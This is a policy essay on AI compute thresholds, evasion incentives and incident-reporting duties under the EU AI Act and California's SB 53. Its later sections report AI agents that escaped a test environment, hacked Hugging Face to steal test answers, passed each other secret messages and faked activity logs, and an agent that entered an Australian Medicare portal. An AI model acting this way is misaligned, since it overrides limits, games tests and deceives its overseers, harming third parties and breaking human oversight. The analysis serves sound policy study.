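A developer can also lawfully avoid some AI rules without relocating or losing customers by training a smaller model, because several laws impose extra duties only above a compute threshold. A developer that stops just short of the threshold is like a French company that stops hiring at 49 employees. Whether many developers will do this depends on how much they would give up and whether anyone checks their compute figures.

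### The lines in the law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and classifies it as posing systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this lower threshold is only indicative, since a model below it may still qualify.

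American state laws set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's main one. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The duties are light unless the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed, gives these definitions. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the attorney general adjust which developers were covered, but legislators changed both provisions to address opponents' concerns.

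New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act now defines large developers by revenue instead of compute (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor of Illinois signed a similar act on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard, because developers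 will operate in these states as well as elsewhere.

The US government was the first to use such a threshold, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Law | Compute line | Other tests | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can add models below the line | The Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department |
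| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the new AI office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the emergency management agency |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | A lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The Secretary of Commerce |

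### Counting one model

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data,

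6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25.

This is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The figures are close to those Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Trained on the same data, a model would reach the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion.

Developers choose both numbers before training starts, so they can know in advance whether they will exceed a compute threshold. This makes it easier to plan around than the American threshold based on share values, which can change on the day a firm has to measure them.

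The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, and laws differ on what else to include. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* include fine-tuning and other material modifications but don't mention artificial data. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations on the main run, 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 1 × 10^24 on generating data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the EU's line, but it would fall below the line, at 9.5 × 10^24, if generating data didn't count.

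Ball and Ramakrishnan say a legal definition also has to settle whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether an experiment counts if it didn't improve the model. They think these questions have answers, but that states may answer them differently, so a developer could be covered in one state and not in another.

### Is compute worth counting?

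Dean Ball had already made an economic argument against thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Companies generally want to grow, so a rule that applies to large banks doesn't usually make banks want to be small. But compute is a cost, so developers would try to use less of it even without a threshold. Compute therefore becomes a worse measure of capability over time without anyone intending to evade the rule, and a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less.

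*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's line. Meanwhile, the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 64 to 125.

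A fixed line would therefore cover models far behind the frontier while missing new ones with the capabilities that worried lawmakers. Ball doubts that raising the line to keep up with the frontier would help. It would then cover only the largest companies, which he says already test their models extensively, while smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If governments leave the line where it is, much of the industry will eventually come under a rule meant for a few firms.

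The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised a different objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A developer can make a model more capable without a matching increase in the training compute that the law counts. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26, although it was better at coding than many frontier models of its time.

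Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not base safety requirements on it alone. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes the same idea as a two-stage system. Developers test every model above the line for dangerous capabilities, and the government restricts only those that turn out to have them. Small companies benefit most, because without a filter they would have to pay for expensive tests of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

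The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In his Hyperdimensional article, Ball accepts that governments could still require reports from developers at the frontier. He objects mainly to using compute to decide which models to regulate more heavily. The current laws do some of both, since a developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold takes on additional duties whether or not anyone has found the model dangerous.

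Regulating models by what they can do, instead of by training compute, creates a worse incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. A developer that avoids testing for dangerous abilities produces the same model and knows less about it, whereas one that avoids a compute threshold by training a smaller model at least produces a smaller model.

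Some dangerous models would fall below any general compute threshold. Specialised tools for biology and chemistry need far less compute than a chatbot, so the 2023 US executive order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that it may be hard to verify how much biological data went into a model, and that some of these models may need too little compute for any threshold to be practical.

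### Who would stop short of the line?

The most advanced developers have the least to gain from staying below a compute threshold. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023, were already above the EU's threshold, and outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above California's. To get back below either threshold, these companies would have to offer a model well behind their rivals'.

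Researchers at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that a language model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations but stopped at 10^25 would therefore end up with an error about 0.9 percent higher. If it had planned to use 5 × 10^26, stopping at the same line would make the error about 22 percent higher. Newer models may follow a different curve, but stopping at the line should still have little effect on error only for developers that would otherwise end up slightly above it.

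Even those developers take some risk. Error falls smoothly as compute increases, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly, so a small increase in error can mean losing a useful ability altogether. A developer that gives up the last sixth of its planned compute can't be sure which abilities that compute would have added.

Followers therefore have the strongest incentive to stay below the compute threshold, but how strong that incentive is depends on the law. In California, a start-up that crosses 10^26 operations with less than $500 million in revenue must publish some basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. Avoiding these duties is hardly worth training a worse model. Heavier duties apply only above that revenue, and a company would have to turn away customers to stay below it.

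The incentive to stay below the compute threshold is stronger for a large company whose main business isn't AI. A retailer or carmaker with billions in revenue is already over the $500 million revenue line when it trains its first big model, so it would take on all the duties at once at 10^26 operations. It may also be satisfied with a model slightly behind the frontier, since it doesn't depend on selling AI.

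The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so a start-up that crosses it faces the same classification as Google. This makes 10^25 FLOP the more likely threshold for developers to stay below. The Commission's power to classify models below the threshold weakens the incentive to stay under it, but only if developers expect the Commission to use that power. If computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold doesn't change, more developers will be close to it.

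### Why bunching would be hard to see

A bunching test, like those economists have applied to French firms and American share values, could show whether developers are deliberately keeping training compute below the threshold. If anyone has run such a test, the result isn't widely known, and the available data would make one difficult to run.

There are very few models to count. Dharmapala had more than a thousand observations just below the $75 million line. When the Institute for Law & AI published its article, only a little over 200 models were known to have used at least 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Few were near 10^25, so an excess of three or four there could easily be chance.

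Many developers also don't publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. Suppose ten developers stopped at 9 × 10^24, and outside estimates could be wrong by a factor of two either way. The estimates would be scattered between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25. The peak would disappear, and some of the ten would appear to have crossed the line.

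The missing figures may not be missing at random either. A developer that has just crossed a line may prefer not to publish its figure, while one safely below can publish without attracting attention. Published figures could then show few models above the line even if developers were training many. By contrast, a regulator that hears only from developers above the line can't see how many stopped just below it.

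Even a clear peak could have another cause. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold. But Chinese developers had other reasons to use less compute, including American restrictions on the chips they could buy. A researcher would need to know how much compute developers would have used without the threshold. Last year's models are a poor guide to this because the compute used at the frontier grows several-fold each year.

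### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

Those chip restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of how AI companies respond to a technical threshold. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both performed calculations above a certain speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI, met both conditions.

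Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with its next chip, selling a version called the H800. These sales were lawful and open, but they worked around restrictions that were supposed to hold back Chinese AI. The modified chips lost some performance, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s.

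In October 2023, the United States revised the rule to drop the test of how fast chips exchange data and restrict chips based on their total calculating performance and their performance relative to size. This brought the A800 and H800 under the restrictions. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less than a fifth of the calculating speed of its leading chip at the time, the H100. The first redesign had given up little that mattered for training, but the second gave up a lot because the revised rule was based on something closer to what the government cared about.

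Some traders broke the law instead. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips. The authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught, so we can't tell from them how much smuggling went undetected or whether the stricter rule increased it.

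A compute threshold would probably affect developers less than the chip limit affected Nvidia. Nvidia risked losing a large market because it couldn't sell chips above the limit to China without a licence. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold takes on duties but can still sell the model. The chip rule is also easier to enforce in one respect, because officials can buy a chip and measure its speed, whereas nobody can tell how many operations went into a model by measuring the finished product.

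### Rules for counting

Without clear rules, developers can report very different totals for similar work. DeepSeek reported direct training costs of less than $6 million for V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that this figure excluded the cost of a more powerful model that V3 had learned from. DeepSeek wasn't breaking any rule, but a law that accepted such narrow totals would encourage other developers to report them.

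Casper and colleagues would count all the resources a developer uses on a project, including those used on failed branches, and treat companies that formally work together as one developer. They would leave out resources that anyone can download for free, because their true cost is often impossible to trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, prefers a narrower count that excludes repeated calculations and abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues believe this would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work.

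Casper and colleagues would not count work toward the threshold if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for national security dangers. If that work counted, a developer close to the threshold could stay below it by testing less. But excluding it gives developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety work. They therefore want developers to justify every exemption and estimate in an itemised report that auditors can check. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, so that a developer that understates one figure may still exceed the threshold for the other.

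More complete rules may be harder to enforce. A compute rule with many exemptions could end up like the French law on works councils, whose careful definition of firm size mattered less in practice than the headcount each firm declared. A regulator might do better with a cruder count of compute that outsiders can check, even if it treats a few developers unfairly.

### Cloud companies as a check

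Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records can provide a rough upper limit on training compute. If a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^25.

A developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP would then have to explain that figure. The records would serve the same purpose as the French payroll data, which were reliable partly because they were collected for another reason.

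The US government started to build such a system. The 2023 order would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this in January 2024, but hadn't finalized it when Trump revoked the order a year later.

A cloud company can usually see how many chips a customer has rented, but not necessarily what they are doing. The developer in the example might have used the chips half the time to answer users' questions rather than for training. It might also have divided its work between several providers, so a regulator would need to combine their records. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports a proposal to monitor computing below the threshold as well. This would make such arrangements easier to notice, but would also require collecting information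 on many customers with no connection to frontier AI.

Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no outside company holds their records. Others rent from companies that have invested in them. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the factories they inspected could no longer choose and pay them. A cloud company that has invested in its largest customer has at least as much reason to avoid asking awkward questions as those auditors had before the change, unless the penalty for a false record is severe.

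Transformer considers it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. The size of the investment is weak evidence of honesty, since Volkswagen invested heavily in its diesel cars and still cheated on emissions tests. But a big training run involves many employees and suppliers who could expose a false figure. Lying is probably a smaller problem than a developer choosing the most convenient of several defensible ways to count its compute.

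### Moving the line

Supporters of compute thresholds all seem to agree that the thresholds need updating. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that the EU should adjust its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission must do so when necessary. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. The three US states can change theirs only by passing another law.

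Whether the line rises or falls matters as much as how quickly it moves. Transformer proposes raising it whenever a generation of models turns out to be safe, which would keep the burden on a handful of leading companies and remove followers' reason to hold back, since the line would move away from them. But as algorithms improve, models can reach the same capability with less compute, so a government worried about a particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, would have to lower the line and cover more companies every year.

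Some researchers would instead count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 might then count as having used several times that many in 2023 terms. But there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, and the result depends on which abilities the regulator chooses to measure. Developers near the threshold would have a strong interest in that choice and know more about the subject than the officials making it.

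A threshold that might change also affects what a developer gains by staying below it. If the Commission could lower the threshold to 8 × 10^24 FLOP next year, a developer that stops training a model at 9.9 × 10^24 may give up performance for nothing. If developers expect the threshold to rise, they may delay a larger model until it does. A published schedule of changes would be fairer to developers, but unpredictable changes would make it harder for them to stay just below the threshold.

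### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a law that applies to companies rather than models. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year or plans to this year. A company couldn't then escape the law by training a slightly smaller model. The law could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection against theft by employees.

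Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try dividing their spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already have ways of dealing with this, including tests of common control in banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such attempts would be obvious among the few companies at the frontier. California, New York and Illinois already count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates.

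Ball's earlier objection to counting compute also applies to his own proposal, because research spending is a cost too, and companies try to reduce it if they can get the same results. The objection is weaker here because a company that finds a cheaper way to train one model usually spends the savings on the next, so its total budget can keep rising even as the compute used for a single model falls.

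Whether a law measures revenue or spending also matters. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it has any revenue. California would impose only its lighter duties on such a company, while a spending test would cover it in full. The advantage of using revenue is that companies already report it for other purposes and usually want it to look high. The definition of AI research is more open to interpretation, and a company just below $1 billion could try to classify some of its research costs as something else.

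Neither company test covers a small firm with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that this is a hard problem and that they can't solve it. They suggest a law could apply to companies that have trained a model above a compute threshold or that spend above a certain amount. To avoid the law, a developer would then have to stay below both thresholds. A company content to trail the frontier might accept that, but one trying to reach the frontier could hardly do it.

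## Reporting duties for frontier AI: will developers disclose?

The American state laws mostly require developers over a threshold to disclose information rather than change their models. Writing a report is cheap, but regulators, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers can use it to learn what went wrong, and this may cost the developer far more than writing it did.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

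Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

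For models with systemic risk, the EU's AI Act sets few deadlines for reporting incidents, but a voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, fills in the details.

| Duty | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the authority of a model | No separate notice, but the developer publishes a report when it releases the model | Tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of knowing that the model will |
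| Safety framework | Publish it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days | Under the code, give it to the Commission's AI Office |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days of finding out, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt | Report "without undue delay"; under the code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | Send a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | No separate report |

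In California, developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and both use California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

### What the penalties are worth

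In California, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring a case, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The developer earns that much in less than half an hour. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million, which is about 11 days' revenue. The Commission has had this power over general-purpose models only since August 2026.

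The decision rule from the deterrence view applies here with one change. The developer's main cost of complying is whatever follows from the disclosure, such as bad publicity, legal fees and a delayed launch. If D is this cost, p the chance that someone else discovers the incident, H the damage from being found out and F the fine, the developer discloses when

D < p × (H + F).

Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $20 million, and being found out would cost it $50 million before any fine, because customers and officials would be angrier about a cover-up. The table shows how likely discovery must be before disclosure becomes cheaper.

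| Fine the developer expects for silence | Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| $1 million (California's maximum for one violation) | 39% |
| $6 million (1 percent of the EU's maximum) | 36% |
| $600 million (the EU's maximum) | 3% |

In this example, California's fine hardly affects what a developer reports. The developer would report incidents that outsiders were likely to notice anyway, and would have little financial reason to report the rest. The EU's fine could change this, but only if developers believe the Commission would impose a fine close to the maximum.

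The costs are invented, and the California figure assumes a single violation. If a court counted each misleading statement or each day of nondisclosure as a separate violation, the penalty could be many times larger. The state can also sue under other laws, as it did in November 2026.

### Making confession cheaper than discovery

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard theory of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They proposed that a firm that confesses should pay slightly less than it would expect to pay on average if it kept quiet. In the example of the 100 firms, with a fine of 80 and a detection chance of 0.1, a firm in breach expects to pay 8, so it will confess if the regulator charges 7.9. Breaking the rule still costs the firm about the same, so it is no more likely to do so than before, but the regulator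 no longer has to investigate it. Firms that dislike risk are also better off, since they pay a small certain sum instead of risking a large one.

On paper, SB 53 is more lenient than this, because an incident isn't in itself a violation and reporting one carries no fine. But a developer that reports an incident may still lose customers or face lawsuits from investors, which the state doesn't control.

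California makes reporting less risky for developers by exempting incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals. But the Attorney General can see the reports and is also the official who can take the developer to court. A promise not to use a report against the developer that filed it would encourage candour, but it would also shield some reckless developers.

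### Why a developer might prefer not to look

A reporting duty can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model the developer uses internally has a serious flaw, and a proper assessment would cost $1 million. If the developer finds the flaw, it must disclose it, at a cost of $20 million. If it doesn't assess the model, there is a 10 percent chance that outsiders will discover any flaw, which would cost the developer $50 million. On average, assessing the model costs $5 million (1 + 0.2 × 20), compared with $1 million for not assessing it (0.2 × 0.1 × 50).

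This leaves out any harm the flaw might do to the developer. If the developer expected an unfixed flaw to cost it more than another $20 million, it would look for one. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by doing it badly or not at all. SB 53 is partly open to this criticism, because large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use. They must also explain in their frameworks how they assess those risks, and follow those frameworks, so they can't stop doing assessments, but they decide how demanding the frameworks are.

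One remedy is to punish developers for failing to look for flaws. If a developer in the example faced a $600 million fine for missing a flaw it should have found, not looking would cost it 0.2 × 0.1 × 650, or $13 million on average, so the assessment would be worth paying for. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies submit anonymised and combined reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem early. Anonymity would help less with a spectacular incident, since only a handful of companies could have caused it.

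### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 was that a developer had broken its own commitments. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released it without them. If so, OpenAI broke the law by not following its framework.

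OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report it published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

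Even agreement on what the wording meant might not have settled the dispute, because OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI violated SB 53. The violation would be hard to call evasion, though, because the company published its interpretation when it released the model. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

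The dispute does give other developers a reason to promise less. Critics can check a company's compliance if its framework commits it to particular safeguards at a particular level of risk, but not if the framework is full of phrases like "appropriate measures". SB 53 makes promises binding but sets no minimum for most of them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice and be honest about it. OpenAI could lawfully have rewritten its framework and published a justification, which would probably have been less embarrassing than the dispute that followed.

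### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

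Arnold and Llerena argue that SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests arguably didn't protect OpenAI. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived the company or only used every means available to finish their task. It was even harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

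On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive than it was at the hearing. The question of catastrophic risk remains open. The office's spokesperson has since said that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

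Under a reporting law, a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report, but an investigation prompted by the report may be the only way to find out. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt. To keep this manageable, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the list of reportable events, since behaviour that is unexpected today may be routine in two years.

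OpenAI published far more about the attack than SB 53 would have required. A report under the law has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

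OpenAI took roughly two months to discover the intrusion, then another 10 to 40 days to disclose it, depending on when in August it found out. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, since a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know. This is fair to an unlucky developer, but it also benefits one with poor monitoring. By SB 53's standard, the disclosure was late unless OpenAI learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August.

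That deadline probably didn't apply, because unauthorised access to a portal is a critical safety incident only if it meets one of the four definitions. Australia wouldn't have learned of the access from a report to the Office of Emergency Services anyway, because SB 53 requires developers to inform officials, not the owner of the computer that their model entered.

A company may take several weeks to establish what an agent did or to get its lawyers to agree on a letter. Since OpenAI did tell the government, a delay for either reason would be slow disclosure rather than evasion. Evidence that OpenAI had first decided to keep the intrusion secret would change this judgement, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

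### California goes to court under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in an environment it should have known was flawed.

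*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. This is a small fraction of SB 53's $1 million maximum, although a court might count many violations. The other demands could matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). A developer deciding whether to stay silent should therefore consider the risk of a suit like this as well as SB 53's penalty.

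The California Attorney General also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. He says it answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

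No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI would have evaded a rule if it hid incidents that it had a duty to report. Openly refusing to hand over documents because it thought the subpoenas went too far would only be contesting a demand. The count of 80 incidents doesn't show whether OpenAI evaded a rule, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI could lawfully have left all 80 unreported, and some may have been trivial.

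Other developers could draw opposite lessons from the case about whether to disclose. OpenAI gave the state a number, and Bonta repeated it when he announced the lawsuit, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Arnold and Llerena had warned that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. But Bonta also sued partly because he thought OpenAI was withholding information, which suggests that saying as little as possible is risky too.

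By late November 2026, no fines seem to have become public for breaking SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. This could mean that developers are complying, that violations have gone undetected, or that the laws require so little that developers are unlikely to break them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check.

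### Do developers accept the rules?

The legitimacy view implies that developers will be more candid with a regulator whose rules they accept. SB 53 looks well designed to encourage this candor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and lets the government check their claims. The federal government has been less predictable. AI executives have complained of ad hoc control from Washington, and when the government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. Tyler would expect an unexplained order to reduce goodwill toward a regulator.

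Developers have also asked for more regulation, including mandatory national rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing, and to maintain cybersecurity throughout development (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*). OpenAI also favours "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws become the basis for a national standard.

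It is uncertain how far OpenAI has changed its mind. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53. But Diario TI points out that in its 2025 letter to the governor, OpenAI argued against conflicting state rules without naming SB 53. OpenAI's leaders did oppose SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

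A sceptic could point to the timing of OpenAI's request, which came a month after it disclosed the attack, when it had good reason to look responsible. OpenAI had also just announced stronger containment and monitoring, so a law requiring these would have meant little extra work for it but would have made its rivals do the same. A national standard could also replace stricter state laws. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter, according to the text on Counsel Stack, but Congress could set a weaker rule and overrule the states.

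Industry has also supported lighter regulation. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that top AI executives met President Trump at the end of September to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. A developer can sincerely want clear national rules and still prefer weak ones. Support for a duty that would burden the developer, such as disclosing every loss of control or letting auditors choose what to examine, would be better evidence of legitimacy.

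### Employees who speak up

In the disclosure example, a developer with a 10 percent chance of discovery would stay silent under California's fine. If 200 employees know about the incident and each independently has a 0.3 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.997^200, or about 45 percent, and disclosure becomes cheaper than silence. A few willing employees can therefore do more to encourage disclosure than a large increase in California's fine, so whistleblower protection is very important for reporting duties.

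SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be protected. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

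The engineer would still have some protection. Existing California law forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 adds the most protection for staff who want to report a grave danger that breaks no rule, and in those cases the engineer's protection could depend on their job description.

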